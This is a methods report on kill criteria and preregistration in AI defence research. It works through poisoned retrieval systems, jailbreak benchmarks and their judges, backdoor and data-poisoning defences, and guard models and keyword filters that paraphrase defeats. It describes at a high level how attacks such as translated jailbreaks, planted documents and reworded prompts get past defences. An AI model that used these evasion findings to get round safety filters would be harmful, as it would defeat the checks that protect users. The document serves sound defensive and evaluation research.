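# Kill criteria in defence research: deciding in advance what would sink a claimed defence

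## What a kill criterion is

A kill criterion is an experimental result, fixed before the experiment runs, that obliges the researchers to withdraw their main claim if it occurs. The claims in this report concern defences, which are changes to a machine-learning model, its training data or the system around it that are meant to make attacks fail. The people who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks, the models and the method of counting, so they can easily arrive at a good number without any dishonesty. This is harder to do when they have specified in advance which result would count as failure.

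Writing down a kill criterion is a form of preregistration, the practice of recording hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before seeing the data. Many of the papers that state kill criteria are recent preprints whose authors registered the criteria themselves, and a reader often has only their word that the criterion came before the result. If the criterion is met, a short account of what was tested and how it failed can still be worth publishing. "Negative benchmark note" is a convenient description of such a paper, not the name of an established genre.

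### What counts as a successful attack

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis (He, 2026), contains most of the parts of a kill criterion. It describes a system that answers questions about the UK's official building guidance. The system retrieves relevant passages from a store of documents and facts from a graph extracted from those documents, then passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. Anyone who can add a document to the store can try to change the answers. In the main test of the defence, planted documents contradicted the official guidance on 72 questions.

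The defence had three layers. A source filter favoured passages from a list of registered official documents. A graph check removed links whose numbers contradicted a table of authoritative values. A citation check compared each sentence of the finished answer with its cited source, and withheld the answer if it could not confirm the sentence.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. In He's experiment, the judge was a fixed scoring rule that counted an answer for the attacker only if it contained the planted value, contained none of the correct values, and was not a refusal. The undefended system answered each of the 72 questions three times, and 34 of the 216 answers counted as successes, giving an undefended baseline of 0.157. The residual attack rate is the rate that remains with a defence switched on.

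A different definition of success would have reversed the result. With all three layers on, the rate under the strict rule fell from 0.157 to zero, while the share of answers that lacked the correct value rose from 0.528 to 0.884. The defence mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. The strict rule also missed one type of attack. In a small side experiment, He planted fabricated amendment notices, and all 18 answers repeated the false value as current law. None counted as a success, because they also gave the true value as the old one.

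The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks that try to make language models comply with harmful requests. Attacks that translated the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that the response contained no refusal phrases. The rate fell to 2.7% when the judge was a language model that scored whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the three models attacked, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

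A kill criterion must also define what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate usually counts goals, not individual attacks, so a harmful request counts as one success if any of several tries works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, that chance is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90 tries.

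### Three comparisons

A residual attack rate of 0.30 could come from either a perfect defence or a useless one, so it supports no claim until it is compared with other numbers.

The undefended baseline is the obvious one. If the residual rate is close to it, the defence has done little and the claim sinks.

Closeness to the clean floor has the opposite meaning. The clean floor is the rate at which the judge reports success when no attack has taken place, and it is often above zero because judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. Then

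expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When α is zero the measured rate equals FPR, so even a flawless defence cannot be expected to score below FPR. Models also comply with some plain requests, and some "harmful" test requests are harmless. In a published set of 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, the rates without any attack ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the model. The floor must also be measured with as many attempts as the attack gets. For the model at 0.31, they obtained 0.83 when a success in any of 50 highly randomised responses to the unaltered request counted. A residual rate near a properly matched floor supports the defence, because the attack then adds almost nothing to the rate without it.

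The third comparison is with a trivial defence, such as refusing everything or deleting text at random. Researchers have often left such comparisons out. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, reviewed 121 papers on prediction methods from a leading machine-learning conference and found that 91% reported no uninformed baseline, meaning a stand-in for guessing. Only 3% made a formal comparison between methods. If a trivial defence does as well as the proposed one at stopping attacks and leaving ordinary use intact, the claim that the proposed mechanism works is in doubt, however few attacks succeed.

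He's results include examples of each case. The threshold for success, registered on 4 October 2026 before the first attack run, was 0.079, from a rule that took the lower of half the undefended rate and 0.10.

| Layer switched on | Residual attack rate | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0% | 42% | 90% |
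| Graph check | 0.167 | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Citation check | 0.046 | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Source filter | 0.023 | 0% | 86% | 92% |

The graph check scores about the same as the undefended baseline and fails. The citation check passes, but a system that refused every question would have scored zero and passed by a wider margin. Six of the seven combinations of layers met the threshold, but four of those six refused 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions. He had also registered a limit of five points on lost accuracy, which would have caught this, but he tested it with only the source filter on.

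The source filter looks like the real success, but a trivial alternative, a plain list of permitted documents, would probably have done much the same. The filter kept planted documents out because they were missing from the official list, without judging what they said.

### The parts of a kill criterion

A usable kill criterion states what the researchers will measure, the value at which they will abandon the claim, the models and transforms it covers, when it was finalized, and what happens if it is met. A transform is a systematic way for the defender or the attacker to rewrite inputs or data, such as paraphrase or translation.

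The measured quantity needs the judge, the definition of success and the number of attempts written into it, for the reasons above.

The threshold has to be a number. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of code review by AI systems, had a sealed rule under which the authors would retract a claim if two conditions gave "similar" results. The results were 126 of 192 and 122 of 178, and the authors retracted the claim. But the rule did not specify how close the results had to be or which test would decide it, as the authors conceded, so less scrupulous authors could have kept the claim.

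A kill criterion tests only the part of a claim that falls within its scope. If it covers one model and one wording, it can refute a claim about that model and wording, but the rest of any broader claim remains untested.

A freeze means that the criterion, and ideally the code and data, will not change after a stated date. Freezes are rarely clean in practice. *TARE* (2026), on defences against hidden behaviours planted through poisoned training data, lists which registrations preceded the data and which came after some results were known. Six of its decisions came after data existed. It also excludes one collapsed training run without a registered rule for doing so, and reports the result both with and without that run.

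A kill criterion puts a claim at risk by attaching a consequence to a bad result. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) registered an outcome that would require renaming what its method achieves, a mild but definite consequence. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026), on experiments that set theories of consciousness against each other, offers a stricter standard. It counts a test as decisive for a claim only if every response listed in advance involves giving up the claim or its registered scope. By that standard, a test is not decisive if researchers reserve the right to blame the judge for a bad result, although the result may still be evidence against their claim.

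### A worked example

Rewrite-First is an invented defence that paraphrases every document before a language model reads it, in the hope that instructions planted in the document will lose their effect. Its registration might read as follows.

> We registered this criterion on 2 March, before any run with the defence switched on, and will not change the code, the judge or the 400 test documents after that date. We will measure the residual attack rate, which is the share of the 400 documents on which the judge finds that the model obeyed the planted instruction, with one attempt per document. We will do this on models A, B and C, with the instructions in their original English, in an English paraphrase and in French. We will withdraw the claim that Rewrite-First defends against planted instructions if the residual attack rate exceeds half the undefended baseline in any of the nine combinations,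 or if deleting half of each document's sentences at random does at least as well on both attack rate and accuracy on ordinary questions. We will not narrow the claim to the combinations that passed. A combination counts only if its undefended baseline is at least 0.40 and its clean floor is at most 0.05.

Suppose that the defence does well everywhere except on model B in French. The negative benchmark note could be this short:

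> **Paraphrasing documents did not stop planted instructions in French.** The experiment tested Rewrite-First on three models and three wordings, with 400 documents in each combination. In eight combinations, the residual attack rate was below half the undefended baseline. On model B in French it was 0.55 (220 of 400), against 0.62 undefended and a clean floor of 0.03, which meets the kill criterion of 2 March. The paper claims no working defence and releases the documents, the judge and all outputs. The experiment does not explain why the French instructions survived, and it did not include an attacker who knew of the defence.

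Withdrawing the claim after one failure in nine is harsh, but the claim was general, and an average over the nine combinations would have hidden the French result. A single failure could also be due to chance. With 400 documents, a rate of 0.32 against a limit of 0.31 would be well within sampling error, and a better criterion would include a rule for such narrow misses. A rate of 0.55 is too far above the limit for sampling error to explain. The authors can still register a new claim about English instructions and test it on fresh documents.

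The last sentence of the note concerns adaptive attacks, those designed against the particular defence under test, which have broken many published defences.

### Limitations, success thresholds and validity checks

Limitations sections serve some of the same purpose as kill criteria. He's thesis states that its findings come from one version of one system, one language model and one country's regulations, which is useful to know. But authors normally write these sections after the results are in, and no result requires them to withdraw a claim.

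A success threshold, or gate, is a value that a result must pass before a paper may make a claim. If the result misses it, the claim is unproven but may still be true. For example, a residual rate of 0.10 would have missed He's threshold of 0.079, even though it would have cut the undefended rate by about a third. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of errors in the working memory of certain language models, distinguished missed criteria from falsification. In one batch of 17 registered criteria, seven failed, but no falsification condition occurred. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) lists ten failures in a "kill ledger" and counts four as full kill criteria and the rest as wrong predictions.

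Validity checks test whether the experiment could have detected failure. The last line of the Rewrite-First registration is one, because when the undefended baseline and the clean floor lie close together, a working defence and a useless one produce nearly the same number. Sample size matters too. With 72 poisoned questions, He calculated, a paired test could not detect a change smaller than five questions, and restarting the system between batches alone shifted eight. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), on audits of AI agents that cause damage, set a minimum of eight pairs of observations for one of its statistics. It obtained only five, so it reported the figure as descriptive. Under a separate criterion, the researchers also demoted the finding they had most wanted to keep.

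### Where the term comes from

Businesses spoke of killing projects before machine learning researchers did. Product developers have long divided projects into stages with a decision point, or gate, between them. *The Stage-Gate Product Innovation System* describes a "go/kill" decision after each stage and, citing surveys by two industry bodies, reports that about 75% of US product developers use some form of the method. Medical-device developers speak of "no go" decisions, and University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 1* recommends technical feasibility as the most important criterion for them. Drug companies also make go/no-go decisions between trial phases, but it is uncertain whether the phrase "kill criterion" came from the drug industry.

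Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, applied kill criteria to personal and business decisions in her book *Quit* (2022). In Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a summary based on the book, she advises adding an "unless" to every goal, such as continuing with a product unless it misses set benchmarks within two months. According to interview notes published by Coaching for Leaders, the best criteria include both a state and a date. Duke was not the first to plan such exits, and it is unclear who coined the term "kill criteria".

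A researcher whose kill criterion is met withdraws a claim and may well continue the project, whereas a manager at a gate stops funding the project. The date in a research criterion shows that the criterion was set before the data came in, while Duke's date is a deadline for reaching some state.

### How often authors say what would refute them

One audit gives a rough idea of how rare such statements are in machine learning, although it did not look at defence papers. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 position papers submitted to these two major conferences. Position papers argue for a view about how the field should work. A language model classified each paper three times, and the majority label was used. Only one paper stated outright what observation would undermine its position. The model also judged that a reader could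 infer a test from all 191, but Yang, Li and Liu call that measure permissive, and it does not separate one paper from another because every paper met it.

The count of one is more reliable, since a second language model gave all the same labels on that item, though it had been given the first model's answers. The sample leaves out desk-rejected papers and rejected papers that their authors withdrew, because neither group is public. Yang and colleagues propose that every position paper end its introduction with a sentence naming the observation or experiment that would undermine its central claim. That sentence would be a start for a defence paper, but it would lack a threshold, a date and a consequence.

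## Residual attack rates and the choice of baseline: defences against poisoned data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on them acquires a behaviour its developers did not intend. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch in an image, so a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. Developers can defend against poisoning by filtering or rewriting the data before training, or by altering the model afterwards. They then want to know how much of the attack remains and how much accuracy the defence removed. Both measurements depend on a baseline, and the wrong one can exaggerate the defence's effect or hide the loss of accuracy.

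### Filtering and rewriting the data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defences against poisoned datasets that make language models fond of a chosen target. The datasets contained short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests, written by a model biased towards the target and stripped of open references to it. For each of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom), the researchers trained four models on the data. They asked each model 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country", and the attack success rate was the share of answers that named the target.

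The main experiment had six conditions, each covering all 16 pairs of model and target. Four of them tested filters. Two filters removed examples with unusual word frequencies, and two used a language model to pick out suspicious examples. One filter of each type was an "oracle", meaning it had information about the attack that no real defender would have. In the fifth condition, another language model paraphrased every answer. The sixth was a control.

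| Condition | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.557 |
| Language-model filter, basic | 0.533 |
| Word-frequency filter, oracle | 0.528 |
| Word-frequency filter, basic | 0.516 |
| Language-model filter, oracle | 0.477 |
| Paraphrase | 0.359 |
| Training on clean data | 0.0025 |

The control is a trivial defence that deletes a random 10% of the examples, not an undefended model. The clean-data figure, which serves as the floor, comes from 32 models trained on similar short answers that the same teacher models wrote without the bias.

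The undefended baseline is harder to find. Draganov and colleagues give a mean of 0.51 over 32 undefended runs, but the individual results in their tables average 0.44. Only the 16 runs whose data came from Gemma-3, one of the two teacher models, fit the reported figure, with a mean of 0.507. Those are the right runs to use, because all the defended runs also used data from Gemma-3.

The researchers also tested their filters on other poisoned data. Both basic filters found every poisoned example in a published backdoor dataset, and the oracle language-model filter found every one in four other test sets. On the new datasets, no filter flagged more than 6% of the examples, although every example came from the biased model. This failure is more informative because the filters worked on other data. The researchers did not run a similar check for paraphrasing.

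### The share of the effect removed

A fall from 0.557 to 0.359 is 20 percentage points. To express it as a share of the attack's effect, let B be the rate before the defence, R the residual attack rate and F the clean floor. Then

share removed = (B − R) / (B − F).

With the control as the starting point, the fall removes (0.557 − 0.359) / (0.557 − 0.0025) = 0.198 / 0.5545, or about 36% of the effect. The floor of 0.0025 hardly matters because it is so close to zero. If it had been 0.30, the same fall would have removed 77% of the effect.

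This measure is also correct when the judge misses some successes, provided that the judge is equally accurate in every condition and the true rate on clean models is zero. By the formula for judge error in the previous section, the difference between two measured rates is (TPR − FPR) times the difference between the true rates. This factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

The choice of baseline B matters more. Paraphrasing removed 29% of the effect relative to the matched undefended baseline of 0.507. It would appear to have removed only 18% relative to the average of 0.44 over all 32 undefended runs, but half of those runs used data from the other teacher model.

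Both 36% and 29% are defensible. Random deletion is a fair comparison for a filter, which also deletes examples, whereas paraphrasing deletes nothing and is more naturally compared with undefended runs. But deleting a random tenth of a fully poisoned dataset leaves it fully poisoned, and Draganov and colleagues found in separate tests that the attack's strength depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. The control runs are therefore close to a second set of undefended runs, and the gap between 0.507 and 0.557 is probably noise from retraining. Nearly all of the gap comes from one model, OLMo-2, which averaged 0.32 undefended and 0.51 in the control. Pooling the control and undefended runs gives a share of 33%.

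The average also hides large differences between targets. Measured against the control, paraphrasing removed about 55% of the effect for Stalin, 39% for Reagan, 36% for Catholicism and 11% for the United Kingdom.

### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose someone had proposed paraphrasing as a defence and registered a kill criterion before these runs. Each of the illustrative criteria below would be reasonable for some claim.

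| The claim falls if paraphrasing... | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the rate more than 0.05 above the clean floor | 0.359 against 0.0025 | Withdrawn |
| leaves the rate above half the undefended baseline | 0.359 against a limit of 0.254 | Withdrawn |
| removes less than a third of the effect, measured from the control | 36% | Stands |
| removes less than a third of the effect, measured from the undefended runs | 29% | Withdrawn |
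| removes less than a quarter of the effect, measured from either | 36% and 29% | Stands |
| raises the rate above the control for any model and target | Rose in 1 of 16 pairs | Withdrawn |
| fails to lower the rate below the control in at least 12 pairs | Fell in 15 of 16 pairs | Stands |

The two rows with a limit of one third differ only in the baseline, but they have opposite verdicts. Authors who wrote "removes less than a third of the attack's effect" without naming the baseline could decide the verdict by choosing a baseline after seeing the results.

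The row about any single pair is harsh for a different reason, which is that one pair's rate can rise by chance. The rate for the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 0.36 to 0.52. With 50 questions per rate, the standard error of that difference is about 0.10, so the rise could easily be chance. A second measure, which also accepted answers naming Ireland, fell from 0.52 to 0.40 for the same pair. This broader measure could not score below the narrower one on the same answers, but its final rate was 0.40 against the narrower measure's 0.52. The two final rates therefore probably came from separate sets of answers, and the gap between them gives some idea of how much the figures vary.

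The right criterion depends on the claim. A developer who wants to train on a suspect dataset needs a strict criterion like the one in the first row, since a model that names the planted favourite in 36% of its answers is still badly biased. Someone who claims only that part of the poison lies in the exact wording needs one of the weaker criteria, and the results support that claim.

Draganov and colleagues compare the defences with the clean floor and conclude that none of them reliably stops the attack. This holds with any of the baselines. They also call the reductions from the strongest defences "marginal", which understates a fall of about a third. Their paper proposes an attack, so its case is stronger the less the defences achieve, which is the opposite of the usual incentive. A defence paper could have truthfully reported the same runs as a 36% reduction.

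In another defence, the researchers trained a classifier on poisoned examples from the four actual targets, which no real defender could do, and discarded everything it did not label clean. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the attack success rate then fell to zero for Stalin but stayed between 0.34 and 0.56 for the other three targets, giving a mean of 0.315. Half the undefended baseline for that model is 0.316 and half the control rate is 0.299, so the classifier meets a rule that requires the rate to halve if the undefended baseline is used, but not if the control rate is.

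### What a defence costs a model that was never poisoned

Draganov and colleagues assessed defences by attack success and by the examples that the filters removed. For defences that alter a trained model, researchers usually also report the drop in accuracy on clean inputs. *TARE* examines this drop on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that scores defences for image classifiers with known backdoors. The benchmark's leaderboard gives each poisoned model's accuracy before and after the defence, and readers take the difference as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor.

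Some of that lost accuracy may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because pruning or retraining can damage any network. To measure this part, the researchers trained an unpoisoned twin of each poisoned model, with the same recipe, training schedule and random seed, and applied the same defence to it. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the "tare", after the container weight that is subtracted when weighing something.

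The benchmark's software blocks attacks with no poison, so a "never-poisoned" twin usually has ten poisoned images in its training set of 50,000. The researchers accepted a twin only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time. In a separate test, they bypassed the check and trained twins with no poisoned images, which changed the tare by at most 0.35 percentage points.

For BadNets, a simple attack that uses a patch as its trigger, they repeated the procedure with 11 random seeds. After plain fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images, the poisoned models lost 1.01 points and the twins lost 0.13. After a defence called SAU, the poisoned models lost 1.39 points and the twins lost 2.70, so SAU did more damage to the models that had no backdoor to remove. Across seven defences, the average reported drop was 2.34 points and the average tare was 1.98.

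The poisoned models started 2.06 points below their twins because poisoning had already lowered their accuracy. The defence widened the gap by 0.36 points, to 2.42. The 0.36 points cannot be taken as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the share of the 2.42-point gap due to removal depends on what the defence would have done to a clean model that started equally low. The researchers tried two ways of producing such a model and got results with opposite signs. They therefore publish the tare beside the reported accuracy loss and do not correct the loss.

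### A scheduler that made defences look free

Fine-tuning appeared to raise accuracy for some attacks on the leaderboard. *TARE* traces these gains to a configuration file. Normally, a setting called the scheduler lowers the learning rate late in training, and the smaller adjustments that follow improve accuracy. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the scheduler is set to lower the rate for the first time at epoch 100, but training stops at that epoch, so the rate never drops. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The original versions of these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark shortened the runs without moving the reductions earlier.

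The affected models are under-trained and start with low accuracy. Fine-tuning supplies some of the training they missed. On the standard ten-class image set, it brought every low-starting model on the leaderboard to between 90.0% and 93.5%. The reported drop in accuracy is the starting accuracy minus the final accuracy, so it is negative for models that start low enough.

To test whether the scheduler was the cause, the researchers swapped the schedulers of two attacks and changed nothing else. They gave WaNet the one that lowers the learning rate and BadNets the one that never does. They then ran three defences (fine-tuning and two related methods, fine-pruning and NAD) on never-poisoned twins, with 11 seeds in each of the four combinations.

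| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence | Mean tare, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as shipped | Never lowered | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped | Lowered | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, as shipped | Lowered | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped | Never lowered | 91.09% | −2.08 |

A negative tare means the defence appeared to improve a model with no backdoor. The sign followed the scheduler in 131 of the 132 combinations of seed and defence. If the attack had been responsible, the sign would have stayed the same within each recipe. Before running the two swapped rows, the researchers registered the expected signs in a self-hosted file, but they already knew the results for the two shipped rows.

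The same thing happened in BackdoorBox, another toolkit, which ships a 200-epoch WaNet recipe that does lower the learning rate. When the researchers cut the recipe to 100 epochs but kept the reductions at their original epochs, the twins' accuracy started 8.61 points lower and fine-tuning appeared to improve it by 6.10 points. When they moved the reductions earlier, fine-tuning changed accuracy by 0.01 points.

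The scheduler also affected the attack success rate. On poisoned BadNets models, the three defences brought that rate to 5% or less in all 33 runs with the shipped scheduler, but in only 15 of 33 with the swapped one. The researchers treat this result as descriptive.

BackdoorBench's overall rating made the problem harder to see. If ΔA is the fall in attack success and ΔQ is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions, the rating is

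½ × [max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1].

Suppose two defences each cut attack success by 0.95, but one leaves accuracy unchanged while the other appears to raise it by three points. Both score 0.975 because the formula counts any gain in accuracy as zero, so anyone who reads only the rating will miss the suspicious gain.

The researchers read 48 papers that cite the benchmark and propose a defence against installed backdoors. They judged that in two, which introduced the defences TSBD and CGD, the claim of no accuracy loss depended decisively on the under-trained models. The TSBD paper reported an average accuracy of 91.34% before the defence and 91.70% after it. When the researchers ran TSBD on never-poisoned WaNet twins, it appeared to raise accuracy by 1.11 points with the shipped scheduler and lower it by 2.59 points with the corrected one. The corresponding changes for CGD were an apparent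 gain of 2.43 points and a loss of 0.41. One person did all the reading and classification, so the count of two is rough.

A low baseline does not change how defences rank against a given attack, because they all start from the same poisoned model. It does distort comparisons across attacks and any claim that a defence improves on no defence at all. The gain is real for someone who has an under-trained, poisoned model. But fine-tuning would have improved that model even if it had no backdoor, so the gain is not evidence that a backdoor can be removed without hurting performance.

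### The utility floor

A ruined model, like one that refuses every question, can have a residual attack rate near zero. An early implementation of one pruning defence in *TARE* reduced some image classifiers to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Successful removal required only a residual attack rate of 5% or less, so these models counted as successes.

The researchers therefore added a utility floor, a minimum level of ordinary performance that a defended model must keep for its low attack rate to count. Image classifiers had to keep their accuracy within 20 points of its value before the defence, and language models had to score at least ten points above chance on a standard multiple-choice test. In the extended runs on BackdoorBench, the floor disqualified 48 apparent removals by a defence called RNP, 18 by D-BR, 14 by ABL and two by the remaining benchmark defences.

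A floor of 20 points is generous, and it covers only the model on which it is measured. ABL, which works by unlearning, removed the BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs. The poisoned models lost about nine points on average, well inside the floor, but their never-poisoned twins lost 33.2. Across seven attacks, ABL destroyed 41 of 50 twins.

This matters because a defender often does not know whether a model is poisoned. If the probability of poisoning is p, the expected cost of applying a defence is

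(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost.

For ABL at p = 0.1, this comes to about 31 points. A leaderboard that tests only poisoned models shows the accuracy loss at p = 1. A kill criterion for a defence meant for routine use should therefore set separate accuracy limits for poisoned and clean models, and require the defence to meet both as well as the limit on attack success.

### Failed predictions and voided runs

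The registered predictions for the scheduler swap held, but many others in *TARE* failed. The clearest case is a repeat of the swap with less poison. The main experiment poisoned 10% of the training images, and the researchers registered four predictions for 5% and 1%. They also registered a "kill line", which would void a group of five models if the attack failed to take hold in three or more of them. An attack counted as taking hold if it succeeded at least 90% of the time before any defence.

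At a 5% poisoning rate, the attacks mostly took hold and the predicted pattern appeared. At 1%, the kill line voided three of the four groups because BadNets took hold in none of its ten models and WaNet with the shipped scheduler took hold in only two of five. A further rule counted a prediction as failed if the kill line voided any group needed to test it, so all four predictions were recorded as failures. Three of them covered both poisoning rates and had held at 5%. The results contradicted the fourth, which was that WaNet would take hold at 1% under both schedulers.

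The kill line works as a validity check, because nobody can measure what it takes to remove a backdoor that was never there. Counting untestable predictions as failures is stricter than necessary and makes the scorecard look worse than the evidence warrants. But it removes the temptation to narrow a prediction afterwards to the part that held up.

The evidence contradicted other predictions. The researchers expected the reported cost of defences to rise as the share of data poisoned by BadNets increased from 5% to 20%, but it fell for all eight defences. They then registered a prediction that it would also fall for two other attacks, each tested with two defences, and it fell in none of the four cases. If they had stopped after BadNets and reported the fall as a general rule, readers could not have known that it did not hold for the other two attacks.

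Another failure concerns ANP, a pruning defence. BackdoorBench tries many pruning settings and keeps the one with the lowest attack success on the test set, within a limit on lost accuracy. A real defender cannot do this without knowing the trigger. The researchers recalculated the results under a rule that ignores attack success and prunes as much as the accuracy limit allows. They had predicted that the tare on BadNets would differ by less than one point between the two rules, but it rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. On a model with no backdoor, the measured attack success is mostly noise, so the benchmark's rule often chose very light pruning, which made ANP's tare look small.

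### Selection among defences

ANP's setting looked good partly because it was chosen in the benchmark after the results were known, and researchers can choose between whole defences in the same way. With seven independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. In the thesis on poisoned building regulations, He guarded against this by registering ten hypotheses with their tests and thresholds, and applied Holm's correction to the seven tests in the main family. This correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next smallest with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit.

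The registration also fixed the direction of the predictions. He had expected that poisoning the graph of extracted facts would work better than poisoning the text. Poisoning the graph worked on 22 of 150 questions and poisoning the text worked on 33, so the thesis reports the hypothesis as contradicted. The registration required the defence to meet its threshold with all three layers on, so he could not test every combination of layers and present the best one as the intended defence.

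The threshold applied to attack success, however, and accuracy still depended on the choice of configuration. The source filter, the layer that favours registered official documents, met the registered limit on lost accuracy by only 0.36 points. In a second registered variant, which handled the graph differently, the same kind of filtering reduced accuracy by 32 points. The thesis reports both results; the first alone would have suggested that the filter had little effect on accuracy.

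## Effects confined to one transform: defences tested under rewording

A defence may stop an attack because it responds to what the attacker wants, or because it matches surface features of the text, such as a phrase, a format or a string of odd characters. Testing a single wording or encoding can't distinguish the two, because the attack success rate would be low either way. Researchers can tell them apart only by rewriting the attack while keeping its purpose. Success under one transform is therefore little evidence that the defence works under others.

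### How surface features produce good results

Guard models score how safe another model's answers are. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased such answers and rescored them with six guard models. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, although both are refusals. Depending on the guard model, between 36% and 75% of the answers first scored as clearly unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same model scored as safe. That figure grows with the number of paraphrases, since one flipped verdict is enough. Training the guard models on paraphrases made flips rarer, and partly helped with new styles such as legalese. For one model, flips among clearly unsafe answers in those styles fell from 58% to 37%, but flips among clearly safe answers rose from 6% to 10%.

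Classifiers can also learn which dataset an example came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could score well by identifying the dataset. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For one language model, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. The usual test therefore overstated how well the classifier worked on new datasets, although it kept much of its ability there.

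The defender's wording can also affect a defence's results. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) covers defences that extract and decode requests hidden in images before checking them. Rewording the defence's instructions without changing their intent affected the results more than any other setting the researchers varied. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the attack, prompts and judge stayed the same, but a guardrail's measured benefit was significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on the text in one internal slot.

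### Seventeen probes and 300 paraphrases

OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested which defences deal with which of these risks, using four small servers that imitate a chat application but run no language model. The first server had no defences. The second had a refusal filter, which rejects requests that match any of eight text patterns. The third had budget controls, which cap answer length, permit only one model and limit requests to five per second. The fourth had the full stack, which combined the filter and the budget controls with a login requirement for the list of tools and a scrubber for leaked credentials.

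A scanner sent 17 probes covering five of the ten risks and counted "findings", or pieces of evidence that a server had behaved insecurely. One probe could produce several findings.

| Risk | Probes | No defence | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (open access to tools) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
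| Leak of the system prompt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Maiorano reports fixing the probes and three hypotheses before seeing any results. As two of them predicted, the total fell at every step from left to right and reached zero with the full stack. The third was that the refusal filter would remove jailbreaks and prompt leaks but not unbounded consumption, while the budget controls would remove unbounded consumption but not jailbreaks. The filter behaved as predicted, but the budget controls also removed the jailbreak findings and two other kinds of finding, so Maiorano classes the hypothesis as partially supported.

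The rate limit caused the discrepancy. All the probes came from one address, and after a burst of requests the server rejected whatever came next, whether or not it was a jailbreak. The first hypothesis held only because of this accident. If the budget controls had stopped only unbounded consumption, the total would have risen at that step, from the 25 findings left by the refusal filter to 30.

Ten repetitions gave identical counts, but this adds little because the servers respond the same way every time. The zero for jailbreaks is also less impressive than it looks, because the filter's patterns and the six jailbreak probes drew on mostly the same well-known attacks.

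None of the three hypotheses concerned paraphrase. To test its effect, Maiorano assembled a larger set of 60 attack templates and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each. The measure this time was the share of requests the server blocked. The table gives results for the refusal filter, with 95% intervals.

| Risk | Blocked in original wording | Blocked after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
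| Jailbreak | 4 of 20, or 20% (8–42%) | 5 of 100, or 5% (2–11%) |
| Leak of the system prompt | 2 of 8, or 25% (7–59%) | 0 of 40, or 0% (0–9%) |
| All five risks | 6 of 60, or 10% (5–20%) | 5 of 300, or 2% (1–4%) |

Even before any paraphrasing, the filter let through 16 of the 20 jailbreaks in the larger set, although it had left no jailbreak findings among the six original probes. The new examples weakened the claim more than rewording did.

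The further fall under paraphrase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The p-values of 0.04 for jailbreaks and 0.02 for prompt leaks were calculated as if five paraphrases of one template were independent, but a filter that misses one of them is likely to miss the others. The paraphrasing model was also told to avoid the original trigger words, which is close to an adaptive attack on a keyword filter. Ordinary rewording might cause a smaller fall.

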